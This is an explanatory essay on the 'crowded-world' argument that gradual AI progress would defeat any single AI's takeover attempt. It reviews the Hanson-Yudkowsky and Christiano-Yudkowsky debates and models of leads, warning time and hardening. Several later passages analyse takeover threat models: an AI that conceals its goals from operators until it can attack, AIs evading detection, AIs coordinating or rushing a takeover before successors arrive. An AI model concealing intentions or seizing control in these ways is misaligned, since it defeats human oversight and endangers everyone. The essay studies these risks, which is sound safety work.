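# Continuous takeoff and the crowded-world argument against unilateral AI takeover

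## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety, the field that studies how to keep AI from causing serious harm, have long worried that a single AI system with goals its developers never intended could overpower humanity and keep control for good. The crowded-world argument holds that if AI improves gradually, such a takeover attempt would fail, though it might do damage. The first system able to attempt a takeover would appear among many others that are almost as capable. By then, governments, companies and network operators would have used earlier AI to protect themselves and tested their defences against weaker attackers.

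Much safety planning depends on whether AI progress will be gradual. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, explains that gradual progress would let developers try safety measures on weaker systems and have some confidence that the measures will carry over to stronger ones. They may get only one chance if an AI improves enormously within days.

Kokotajlo (2019) gives one of the most compact statements of the view in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, which argues against it. In Kokotajlo's paraphrase, proponents of the view expect something like the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread over many projects that trade technology and steal it from one another. They expect the leader always to face "other projects and other AI that are only slightly less powerful", and coalitions to form against it. Kokotajlo later added a note that the rebuttal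 contained a big mistake. This removes one objection to the view, but the view still needs support.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. AI capability rises without large jumps.
2. Several developers stay close to the leader.
3. People put the weaker systems to defensive use.
4. Defences are in place before the threat they answer.
5. Enough of the other AIs do not join the attacker.

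Therefore no single AI can take over alone.

In a unilateral takeover, one AI system seizes lasting control against everyone else's resistance. Copies of one system acting together count as one system, however many there are.

Any one of the five premises can fail while the other four hold. The most familiar failure is a sudden jump in capability. CeSIA gives nuclear weapons as a historical example, a jump in explosive power. An AI that made such a jump would have no near-equals, even if developers had been evenly matched a month earlier.

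Smooth progress can also leave the followers behind. One company might buy up most of the compute (the computing power needed to train, run and experiment on AI systems) and use each model to help build the next. Its rivals would also improve smoothly, but more slowly.

Close rivals to the attacking AI also protect no one unless someone assigns them to guard something. Companies may use a model almost as good as the attacker to draft contracts, or keep it unreleased, while a hospital with a vulnerable network has no access to it. The idea that AIs could do the guarding dates back to at least 2007, when the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro told a Stanford audience that humans would probably be too slow to monitor AIs, but that "AIs could monitor AIs". A transcript of his remarks appears in the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on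 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

Defenders who are willing to act may still act too late. Hardening time is the time between a threat becoming foreseeable and defences against it being widely in place, and it has to be shorter than the warning period. In the same comments, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, conceded that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in all-out conflict with the world of 2014, which was completely unprepared. He would be "quite surprised" if that were still so once human-level AI looked plausible. His forecast depends on institutions acting on the warning that a gradual rise gives them.

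The other AIs may not resist. *The Polarity Problem* gives a thought experiment in which any given superintelligent AI has a ten per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that it has the goals people want it to have. If only one such AI exists, humanity's chances are about one in ten. If many exist, a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, which may be enough for people to survive as partners in a coalition. This reasoning holds only if each AI's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'. CeSIA compares a world of similar AI systems to a farm monoculture, because a single flaw in the shared design can affect every system at once. In that case, the ten per cent chance applies to the whole population together, and having many AIs doesn't improve humanity's chances.

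If each of the five premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. The joint probability is probably higher, because the premises are not really independent. Gradual progress, for example, makes it easier both for rivals to keep up and for defenders to prepare. If one premise is false, there is one less reason to expect an AI's takeover attempt to fail, but it could still fail.

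### Takeoff, speed and continuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A child who learns chess from a parent goes through a similar period, which starts when the child first wins a game and ends when the parent can no longer win.

Takeoff speed is how much calendar time this period takes. A takeoff is continuous if capability rises without large jumps, so that slightly less capable systems come before each new level of capability. CeSIA notes that a fast takeoff can be continuous and a slow one discontinuous. For example, a lift rises quickly but passes through every height, while a person who climbs one stair an hour rises slowly but in jumps.

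A takeoff could be fast even if it is continuous, with each AI system only slightly more capable than the one before. Suppose each new system is 10 per cent more capable than its predecessor on some scale. After a hundred steps, capability has grown by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. This takes more than eight years if each step takes a month, but only a little more than three months if each step takes a day. The usual proposal for how steps could become that short is a software-driven speedup, in which AI improves algorithms and training methods while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

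Published forecasts have had this general shape but a different pace. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Alexander compared this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

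### Lead, margin and decisive advantage

Premise 2 requires rivals to be "close", which can be measured in time or in capability. A lead is the calendar time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. A capability margin is how much more the leader can do than the follower at a given moment. Two cars travelling ten seconds apart are about 80 metres apart at 30 kilometres an hour, but more than 330 metres apart at 120. Likewise, AI developers who stay a constant few months apart can end up with very unequal systems if progress accelerates.

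Bostrom's 2014 term "decisive strategic advantage" means technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. An adult can easily win a tug-of-war against one six-year-old but would probably lose to thirty. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The crowded-world argument similarly holds that an AI system that could overrun the world of 2014 may be unable to overrun the world that exists by the time anyone can build it.

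### Where the argument came from

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts over whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson and Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use a set of tools to improve those same tools in private until it can emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the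 early 1970s and displaced hardly anything. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, applied this reasoning to whole economies, which should improve most smoothly of all.

Hanson also listed factors that affect how much better the best competitor in a field is than the next. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when earlier wins make later ones more likely. It narrows when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when they need inputs from one another. Early life on Earth seems to have wiped out every alternative form of life. Farming and industry spread far more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

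Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. Natural selection produced ever more elaborate animals while selection itself hardly changed, and human brains produced science while the brain stayed the same. An AI able to redesign itself would be both the improver and the thing improved. Yudkowsky argued that such an AI would make little progress until it passed some threshold of ability, and would then take off. Engelbart's failure is weak evidence against this, because the people in the laboratory had better tools but the same brains. It does count against the looser idea that any good self-improving toolkit will leave its competitors far behind.

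Hanson saw a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and understood Yudkowsky to put the chance at over 10 per cent. Nearly a decade later, Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, came close to the current form of the crowded-world argument. Hanson wrote that firms and nations are already more powerful than individuals, but that law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them in check. To escape those checks, one small team's AI would have to become better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined, including other AI teams.

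Bostrom's 2014 book turned the dispute into a comparison between the duration of the takeoff and the time gap between competing projects. If takeoff lasts days, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. For durations in between, either outcome is possible. AI Impacts, a research group, records that Bostrom used "fast" for minutes to days, "moderate" for months or years, and "slow" for decades or centuries.

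Christiano (2018) gave "slow" a new meaning in *Takeoff speeds*. Christiano expected somebody to build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, and expected that version to bring military capabilities almost as great. This expectation connects gradual progress to a crowded world. As a test, Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and doubles over a complete eight-year interval before it first doubles within two years.

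"Continuous" is a safer term than "slow" because a takeoff can pass this test and still end very abruptly. Imagine an economy that doubles in eight years, then four, then two, then one, with each later doubling also taking half as long as the one before. The first four doublings take fifteen years. The next ten, which multiply output about a thousandfold, all happen in the sixteenth. Real limits would interrupt such a series at some point, but the definition doesn't include any. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* also argues that a smooth takeoff might well be faster in calendar time than a sudden one, because AI would speed up AI development all along and not only at the end.

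### What the conclusion leaves open

If all five premises hold, they rule out only a narrow kind of takeover. Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) distinguishes several ways AIs could hold a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. In the unilateral case, one AI could take over without help from other AIs. In the coordination case, a group of AIs could take over by acting together, and would be able to arrange this. In another case, many AIs seek power within a short period without any agreement, and their separate efforts add up to a takeover. The crowded-world argument applies directly to the unilateral case. It applies to the others only through premise 5, which is about whether AIs join an attack already under way.

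A crowded world could even make a coalition of AIs more dangerous. An AI that cannot take over by itself has reason to keep following instructions, so it stays useful and companies keep installing more systems like it. Each installation adds little risk, but together they could give untrustworthy systems more combined power than everyone else.

An AI can also recruit people. In the comments under Grace's post, Kokotajlo suggested that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge. Even an AI that wins nothing can do terrible harm, because domination is much harder than destruction.

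Humans could also lose control to AIs without an attack by anyone. Hanson noted in 2017 that every generation has slowly lost control of the world to the next, despite wills, contracts and other attempts to bind the future, and that AI successors could continue the pattern. Hanson thought the problem was very hard and "not obviously worth solving". People who want humans to stay in charge will think it is worth solving, but balanced competition among AIs doesn't help them, because humans can lose influence to all the competitors at once.

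Finally, the AI may do exactly what its owners ask, and a government or company with the leading system could use it to seize power over everyone else. None of the five premises is about people's motives. According to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, whoever has the first AI after a sudden takeoff controls the whole process, while a slower takeoff makes it more important to be able to steer government and corporate policy. Close rivals might stop a company from seizing power, but they would be less able to stop a government that had taken control of all the rival developers in its own country.

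## Conceptual arguments about whether AI capability rises gradually

In 2018, Christiano made the best-known case for the first premise, that AI capability rises without large jumps. The argument starts from the fact that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the better version, so somebody usually builds it sooner. Christiano expected the same of AI, and argued that a slightly less intelligent AI would speed up economic growth almost as much and bring almost as much military power. The world would therefore have changed enormously before the strongest systems arrived. For example, Christiano imagined AI raising annual economic growth to 50 per cent some years before raising it to 100 per cent.

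*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay that compares the two sides, explains why a worse version of a technology usually comes first. Most technologies combine many small inventions and can work fairly well without some of them. Each invention may go from useless to working almost overnight, but the technology improves gradually. For example, the arquebus, an early gun that preceded muskets and rifles, was easier to use than a crossbow and did more damage, but it fired more slowly and much less accurately.

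Christiano also gave an economic reason. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have made enormous profits by raising half as much and training an AI that could merely transform the world. Similarly, a rival seeking military power could have spent less, earlier, and used the resulting advantage to seize the company's assets. This reasoning assumes that investors can see which technology will be profitable and are free to fund it.

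### The world-output test

Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. In an online debate about Christiano's 2018 essay, he put actual growth at 3 to 4 per cent (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

A takeoff can fail this test without any jump in AI. In the discussion under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano considered a simple case in which AI output triples every year and adds to what humans produce. If human output is 1, world output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was only 1/81, so the total rose from just over 1 to 2 in those four years. Ordinary growth in human output makes this a full doubling, and the takeoff narrowly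 passes.

Suppose AI output grows tenfold every year. The first one-year doubling of world output then begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as humans. Apart from ordinary growth, world output has risen by only about an eighth in the previous four years, so the takeoff fails the test even though AI output has grown smoothly.

In this discussion, Christiano raised his estimate of the chance that takeoff would fail the test from 30 per cent to 40 or 50 per cent. Nearly all of that probability was on cases that would narrowly fail. He gave less than 10 per cent to scenarios in which AI leaps ahead without passing through intermediate levels of capability. The smaller figure matters more for the crowded-world argument, because that argument depends on AIs being nearly equal, not on how fast the economy grows.

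Yudkowsky objected to the test because he thought economic output can lag far behind AI's capabilities. In his debate with Christiano, he expected economic growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone. He argued that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the delay after that was bureaucratic. He also argued that flawless machine translation would not remove most barriers to trade and migration, and that the technology behind a true self-driving car might end the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car. Christiano answered that AI could also improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. He thought some governments might obstruct this, but that it was improbable all of them would.

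Even if Christiano is right about factories, an attacker doesn't have to wait for a permit. World output reflects how much people use AI, and a system could become dangerous in a laboratory before many people use similar systems. Slow adoption therefore casts doubt mainly on the premise that people will use weaker systems for defense.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago and their brains are still alike in most respects, yet only humans build nuclear power stations. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of humans' brain technology but less than 10 per cent of their impact. If small changes to an ape's brain had such large effects, small changes to an AI might too.

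Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for technological ability. A chimpanzee's survival hardly depends on designing machines or accumulating knowledge. Natural selection does not favor a trait because it would help distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of human culture goes to groups. A simple change that would have made apes far better at technology could therefore have gone unused for a very long time. AI developers constantly try to make their systems more useful, so they should find such a change early, while those systems are still weak.

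According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), someone who selected for human-like success could have produced creatures that had chimpanzee-sized brains and resembled humans but were somewhat less capable.

Yudkowsky objected that Christiano had explained why AI might develop differently from human intelligence without showing that it would. Evolution selected human ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brain could also do nuclear physics. So there is at least one kind of mind that a small addition enables to work in many new fields at once. AI researchers could come across another such mind, whatever they were trying to build.

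In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's answer and suggested that culture may by its nature become valuable abruptly. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly from the last, the skill passes through an average of 10 people before someone gets it wrong. With a 95 per cent chance it passes through 20, and with 99 per cent through 100. A steady improvement in memory or attention could therefore quickly make culture much more useful, even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along. Ngo gave a 40 per cent chance that other animals lack advanced culture mainly because it would be of little use to them. The explanation closest to Christiano's, that evolution did not select for it directly, got 45 per cent, and the skills being too complex for them to acquire got 15 per cent.

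Ngo also doubted that researchers would avoid evolution's oversights. For example, the AI field dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's systems, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them. Developers may also train AI on whatever tasks are easiest to measure and hope the skills carry over to others, in which case they, like evolution, would not be aiming directly at usefulness. One commenter replied that the goal of a search matters more than the skill of the searcher, so developers who keep checking how useful their systems are will notice gains that evolution ignored, even if they search just as blindly.

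Christiano's answer weakens the analogy, because a change in what evolution rewarded could explain much of the sudden rise of humans. Human evolution still shows that a jump is possible, but a single case gives little idea of how likely another is. Today's language models also learn from human writing from the start, so they are unlikely to repeat the step of acquiring culture. Ngo mentioned another difference that favours gradual progress. People can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, so an incomplete AI can be valuable, whereas a wild animal has to be able to do everything it needs to survive.

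### A missing insight

General intelligence might depend on one simple idea that nobody has had yet. If so, whoever found it could go from an unimpressive system to a very powerful one in a single step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps in technology are rare (a later section examines this record). Anyone who expects a jump on these grounds therefore needs reasons to think both that intelligence is unusually simple, even among simple inventions, and that such inventions tend to cause jumps.

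Yudkowsky thought the supposed rule had too many exceptions. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and 10 per cent of its transactions. AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, contained little that was new to AI but broke the trend in how well programs played Go. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 then startled researchers who predict the shapes of proteins, even though the first AlphaFold had already surprised them.

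Christiano attributed AlphaGo's success to how little effort had gone into Go programs before it. As he and Yudkowsky discussed, progress can leap when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual programmers. Once an industry is investing hundreds of billions of dollars, the easy gains are gone and it is hard to pull ahead. In a follow-up discussion, Yudkowsky summarized Christiano's view as the claim that valuable secrets exist only where the industry is tiny and the invention has almost no direct value. Christiano replied that the more people have searched an area, the more confident one can be that a big improvement will take a lot of work.

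How hard people have searched an area depends on how broadly it is defined. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with total investment in better transport, but few people were working on powered flight. Yudkowsky argued that the AI industry could similarly invest a trillion dollars while the decisive prototype remained outside the mainstream. Somebody might then put a billion dollars into that approach before anyone else had tried it with a hundred million. Christiano agreed that a jump in capability would be more likely if the industry's spending also jumped, for example from $100 billion over its whole history to $1 trillion in a single year.

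Heavy investment thus makes a surprise less likely along the path that everyone is following, but it is much weaker evidence against a surprise from an approach that most investors ignore. Cheap computing power could make such a surprise worse. Ngo pointed out that if new ideas and computing power multiply each other's value, an idea found late will cause a bigger jump, because there will be far more compute to run it on. If more compute can instead replace new ideas, its steady growth will make progress smoother. Ngo guessed that AI had been moving towards the first situation, as researchers relied less on task-specific knowledge.

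### Self-improvement

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a mind able to improve itself would either run out of improvements quickly or take off, because its progress would stay steady only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate. Christiano replied ten years later that AI systems mediocre at improving themselves will come before systems that are very good at it. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he suggested that AI might at some point double the productivity of the whole field of AI research, with the next doubling taking perhaps six months and the one after that three. In this scenario, AI overtakes human researchers at about the time it works as fast as they do, so its contribution never goes straight from nothing to everything. He argued that if an AI could transform itself in a day, one that could do it in a month would have existed years earlier and taken off first.

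Yudkowsky answered that the mediocre stage could be very short. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building simple AI systems, which is a very short time on an evolutionary scale. The equivalent for AI might be a month or an hour. He also questioned whether anyone could measure the "speed" of AI research. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a given task requires, or how quickly the ratings of game-playing programs rise.

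*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that the argument from self-improvement gives a reason to expect very fast progress once AI reaches human level, but that it doesn't establish how progress gets from its present speed to that one. Progress could get there by accelerating steadily. A jump would require AI systems below a certain level to run out of improvements while those just above it kept finding more. AI Impacts adds that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate anything. A later section covers the results of economists' attempts to model whether AI self-improvement would.

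### Critical thresholds

To show how such a threshold could work, Yudkowsky used the first nuclear pile, a reactor built at the University of Chicago. Each neutron in a pile sets off reactions that produce an average of *k* neutrons in the next generation. If *k* is below 1, a single neutron leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons in total. At *k* = 0.999, the chain produces about 1,000 neutrons and dies out. If *k* is just 0.2 per cent higher, at 1.001, one neutron becomes about 22,000 after 10,000 generations, and the number keeps growing until something stops it.

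Smooth changes in what goes into a machine can produce an abrupt change in what it can do. This counts against Christiano's claim that a slightly worse AI would have nearly as large an effect. An almost-critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the critical one, but saying so would give no idea of what was coming. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not aircraft that flew 80 per cent slower. An earlier system may contain 95 per cent of the later one's technology and have very little of its power.

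The pile also shows that an abrupt change can come with warning. Each starting neutron leads to a total of 10 neutrons at *k* = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, so anyone measuring this total can see the threshold approaching. Just past the threshold, growth is slow at first, and one doubling takes almost 700 generations. Physicists knew what to measure because they understood chain reactions, but AI developers have no equivalent theory for working out whether self-improvement has a threshold or how close it might be.

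An AI's situation can also create a threshold, even if its abilities rise smoothly. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to get caught. A slightly better AI that could hide everything would attack. Its operators would see only good behaviour until then, and might conclude that their safety methods worked. This example challenges the crowded-world argument more directly than the nuclear pile does, because defenders would get no visible warning even if near-equal AIs existed.

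AI Impacts uses a hypothetical gun to answer arguments from thresholds in general. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets reached 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump, but value for money would hardly change, since the new gun would cost far more. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern to some extent, because they were a jump in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in destruction per dollar.

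This reply works well for thresholds that buyers and sellers can see in advance, but less well for an ability that nobody set out to build, such as perfect concealment. It also does little to address the danger of a weapon, which depends on how powerful the weapon is, whatever it cost to develop.

Christiano expected AI to reach one important threshold early, the ability to learn anything it needs given enough time. He reasoned that if this ability is very useful, developers will accept slow and expensive systems to get it, and the first AIs to have it will be weaker than humans. Yudkowsky found this quite plausible but asked what would happen when an excited company gave such a system a hundred times more computing power.

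### How far argument alone can go

Even without new evidence, arguments can expose faulty inferences. Yudkowsky's examples show that gradual technical progress doesn't guarantee a gradual rise in power, and Christiano's replies show that self-improvement doesn't guarantee a jump. But examples can't show how common either outcome is. We can easily think of technologies with and without thresholds, and the dispute is over which kind AI will be.

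Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet on which their views predicted different outcomes, and discussed Codex, an early coding model from OpenAI. Christiano guessed that its value would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised by five years of stagnation, or by a leap within two years and adoption by programmers everywhere. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, after years of successively better models. This fits Christiano's expectation that AI would become useful in steps, but it is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, which allowed for almost any course before the end. Yudkowsky agreed that 10 per cent growth in world output, clearly caused by AI, would look much more like the future Christiano expected.

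Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?*, called the debate disappointing because it had changed so few minds. Ngo's reasoning suggests why. The rise of humans supports the argument that AI will improve itself very fast. Christiano's point about selection undercuts that support, and Ngo's essay is an objection to that point. Even a good objection this far removed from the original question should barely change anyone's view of it, and Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

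Rob Bensinger, who has often explained Yudkowsky's views, compared the dispute to an argument in the early twentieth century between two people who know no nuclear physics. One imagines an atomic bomb as an improved version of TNT, and the other as a small sun. They disagree about how big an advance it would be, and neither can convince the other until someone learns more about atoms.

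## How much continuity the argument requires

Even if AI capability rises without jumps, as Christiano expects, one AI could still become able to take over alone. The crowded-world argument also requires that the leader's capability margin over its rivals stay small and that the hardening time be short enough for defences to be ready in time. Both conditions depend on how fast progress is.

### The margin and the warning

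The first condition can be written as

*r* × *L* < *W*

*L* is the lead in calendar months, and *r* is the number of months of ordinary progress the leader makes per calendar month, where "ordinary" means the pace before AI began to speed up AI research. If the follower makes the same progress as the leader, but *L* months later, the capability margin is *rL* months of ordinary progress. *W* is the margin an AI would need to defeat everyone else.

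Suppose the leader is four months ahead. At the ordinary rate of progress, that lead equals 4 months of ordinary progress. At double the rate it equals 8 months, and at ten times the rate it equals 40. The follower is four months behind in all three cases, but in the last case the gap is about as large as the one between the first version of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and the models of early 2026.

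A margin this large takes time to develop. If the leader suddenly accelerates to ten times ordinary speed, and the follower does the same four months later, the margin is 13 months of ordinary progress after one month, 22 after two, 31 after three and 40 after four. So, strictly, *r* is the leader's average rate over the last *L* months.

Nobody has measured *W*. It rises when defenders secure their networks and use near-equal AIs for defence, and it falls when a new technology favours attackers. If *W* were 24 months, winning with a four-month lead would require progress to reach at least six times its ordinary speed, and winning with a one-month lead would require at least 24 times.

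The argument can also survive a small enough jump. If only the leader makes a jump worth *J* months of ordinary progress, its margin rises to *rL* + *J*. With a four-month lead, ordinary speed and a *W* of 24 months, the leader could jump ahead by almost 20 months and still be unable to win. So perfect continuity is neither necessary nor sufficient for the first condition.

The second condition is

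*H* < *T*

*H* is the hardening time. *T* is the warning, the calendar time between when a threat becomes foreseeable and when the first system able to carry it out arrives. If the threat becomes foreseeable *G* months of ordinary progress before such a system, then *T* = *G*/*r*. Faster progress therefore shortens the warning and enlarges the margin by the same factor.

Now suppose *G* is 24 months and *H* is 9 months. Defenders have 24 months of warning at ordinary speed and 12 at double speed, both of which are enough. At ten times ordinary speed they have 2.4 months, which is far too little.

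Defenders can use AI too, but it may speed up only part of their work. Suppose the nine months consist of six months of research and three months of installing the results in hospitals, banks and power stations. If AI makes the research ten times faster but doesn't speed up installation, hardening still takes 3.6 months. Laws may be even harder to speed up. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 essay on OpenAI's strategy, notes that regulation often responds to events, and that governments need time to draft, approve and implement it.

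This essay also points out that when a company holds back its systems, released AI progresses less continuously. Outsiders may then see a jump where the company's own staff saw steady improvement. If outsiders learn of each advance two months late, a warning of 2.4 months shrinks to 0.4 months, or about twelve days.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum and has called for faster development of defensive technologies, acknowledged this difficulty on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024. He considered it a fair criticism that many of these technologies would matter enormously if powerful AI were 50 years away but could not be ready in five. His forecast ranged from five years to 500, so he thought some work was worthwhile across the whole range. This is a sensible way to divide effort under uncertainty, but the criticism he accepted implies that *H* exceeds *T* for many defences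 if AI arrives early.

The two conditions also affect each other, because an unprepared world is easier to defeat. In the illustration, hardening is too slow once progress exceeds about 2.7 times its ordinary speed (24 divided by 9). At that speed, the leader's margin is still too small to win if *W* is 24 months. But if *W* is only 12 months in a world without the new defences, a four-month lead is enough at three times the ordinary speed instead of six.

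### Three kinds of growth

Buterin discussed "polytheistic AI", in which every country, and perhaps every company and person, has its own AI, so that none can take over the world. He thought any political theory based on human history would prefer this to a single all-powerful AI, but he feared the balance would be unstable. Whether the balance holds depends on how the AIs grow.

In the first of Buterin's three cases, every AI grows at the same exponential rate, so the ratios of power between them never change. If capability doubles every year on some scale, an AI that starts 25 per cent ahead of its rival stays 25 per cent ahead, and its lead in time stays just under four months. In the terms of the first condition, *r* is constant.

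The second case is growth that is faster than exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. A small advantage then turns into a larger and larger ratio. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, gives a formula for this kind of growth and applies it to national economies:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*(*t*) is output at time *t*, *Y*₀ is output at the start, and *k* is a constant that sets the pace. Under this formula the growth rate is proportional to output, so the larger economy always grows faster. Take two economies that start at 100 and 80, and choose *k* so that the formula would make the larger one infinite after 100 months. (Real limits would intervene before then.)

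| Month | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 200 | 133 | 1.5 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 286 | 3.5 |
| 99 | 10,000 | 385 | 26 |

The smaller economy stays exactly 25 months behind. It reaches 100 in month 25 and would reach 10,000 in month 124. The leader can thus become 26 times as large as the follower without any jump, even though the follower never falls further behind in calendar time.

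However, the formula treats each economy in isolation. Forethought notes that if countries trade, the relevant unit is the trading bloc, so a country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the other three quarters if they traded with one another. Followers can also copy the leader's discoveries, which Davidson found the most convincing objection. A group of AI developers that shared its advances could likewise hold back a leader who worked alone. One commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought even a small nation could do so with a head start of years, or perhaps months, in an AI-driven speedup, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

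Buterin's third case is a sudden step, in which somebody discovers nanotechnology, a way to get a hundred times more computing power, or a much better algorithm, and can use it at once. The discoverer then finds the other available improvements before anyone else and takes over everything. Buterin called this the worst case, and doubted that competitors in such an unpredictable field would stay close to one another.

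Whether a step ends that way depends on its size and on how long the discoverer can keep it secret. An algorithm that rivals can copy within a week gives the discoverer little time to find the next one. Buterin's worst case requires the first discovery to lead to others faster than it leaks.

### Abrupt outcomes from smooth progress

An attack can have a threshold at which a small gain in an AI's reliability greatly raises its chance of success. Suppose a takeover requires 50 steps to all succeed. An AI that succeeds at 90 per cent of such steps has about a 0.5 per cent chance of completing the plan. At 99 per cent the chance is about 61 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it is about 95 per cent. Someone tracking the AI's reliability would see it improve gradually, while its chance of taking over went from negligible to very high.

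The calculation assumes that the steps do not become harder. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) that they would. As AIs improve, people who use them also get better at defence and at research on controlling AI. An AI that could complete 99 per cent of the steps against this year's defences might complete only 90 per cent against next year's. Barak's point holds if defenders have the better AI and have time to use it, so it depends on the second condition.

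Concealment is harder to deal with, as with Yudkowsky's imagined AI that attacks only once it can hide everything. A commenter on Barak's essay described the problem with two levels of capability. Above level *X*, AIs that secretly pursue their own goals can reliably avoid detection. At a much higher level, *Y*, they can take over. Researchers can study these AIs only below *X*, but their safety methods have to keep working up to *Y*. The AIs that researchers catch may also be a poor guide to the others, because they are the ones that are bad at hiding.

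If AIs reach level *X* before defenders take the threat seriously, *T* shrinks even though progress is slow. Defenders could still prepare for attacks they had only imagined, but they would have to persuade companies and governments to pay for protection against AIs that seemed to behave perfectly.

Barak considered this unlikely because the AIs would have to hide their intentions almost perfectly while still making mistakes at other work. Each generation would also have to care about a takeover that only a later generation could carry out. He expected the tendency to act covertly to change gradually from one model to the next, so people would notice it well before AI became superintelligent. The commenter asked whether he would change his mind if all such AIs were perfectly allied, and therefore willing to wait for one another. The fifth premise of the crowded-world argument, that enough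 of the other AIs do not join the attacker, already excludes much of that possibility.

If the AIs are rivals, waiting lowers each one's chance of taking over. Another participant in the discussion suggested that an AI might attempt a takeover with only a 10 per cent chance of success, because stronger AIs were coming and it would not get a better opportunity. Faster progress would strengthen this motive, since each AI would expect its replacement sooner. A failed attempt would give defenders a very clear warning, but at those odds one attempt in ten would succeed. An AI has much less reason to hurry if its successors will share its goals.

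### The dispute over a single critical try

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. One of their reasons is that humanity gets only one chance to align such a system. The book's online material, which a reader quoted in the discussion of Barak's essay, divides time into Before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone and people can learn from their failures, and After, when a superintelligence or a set of them could kill everyone if it preferred to. It argues that methods people have tested only Before must work After.

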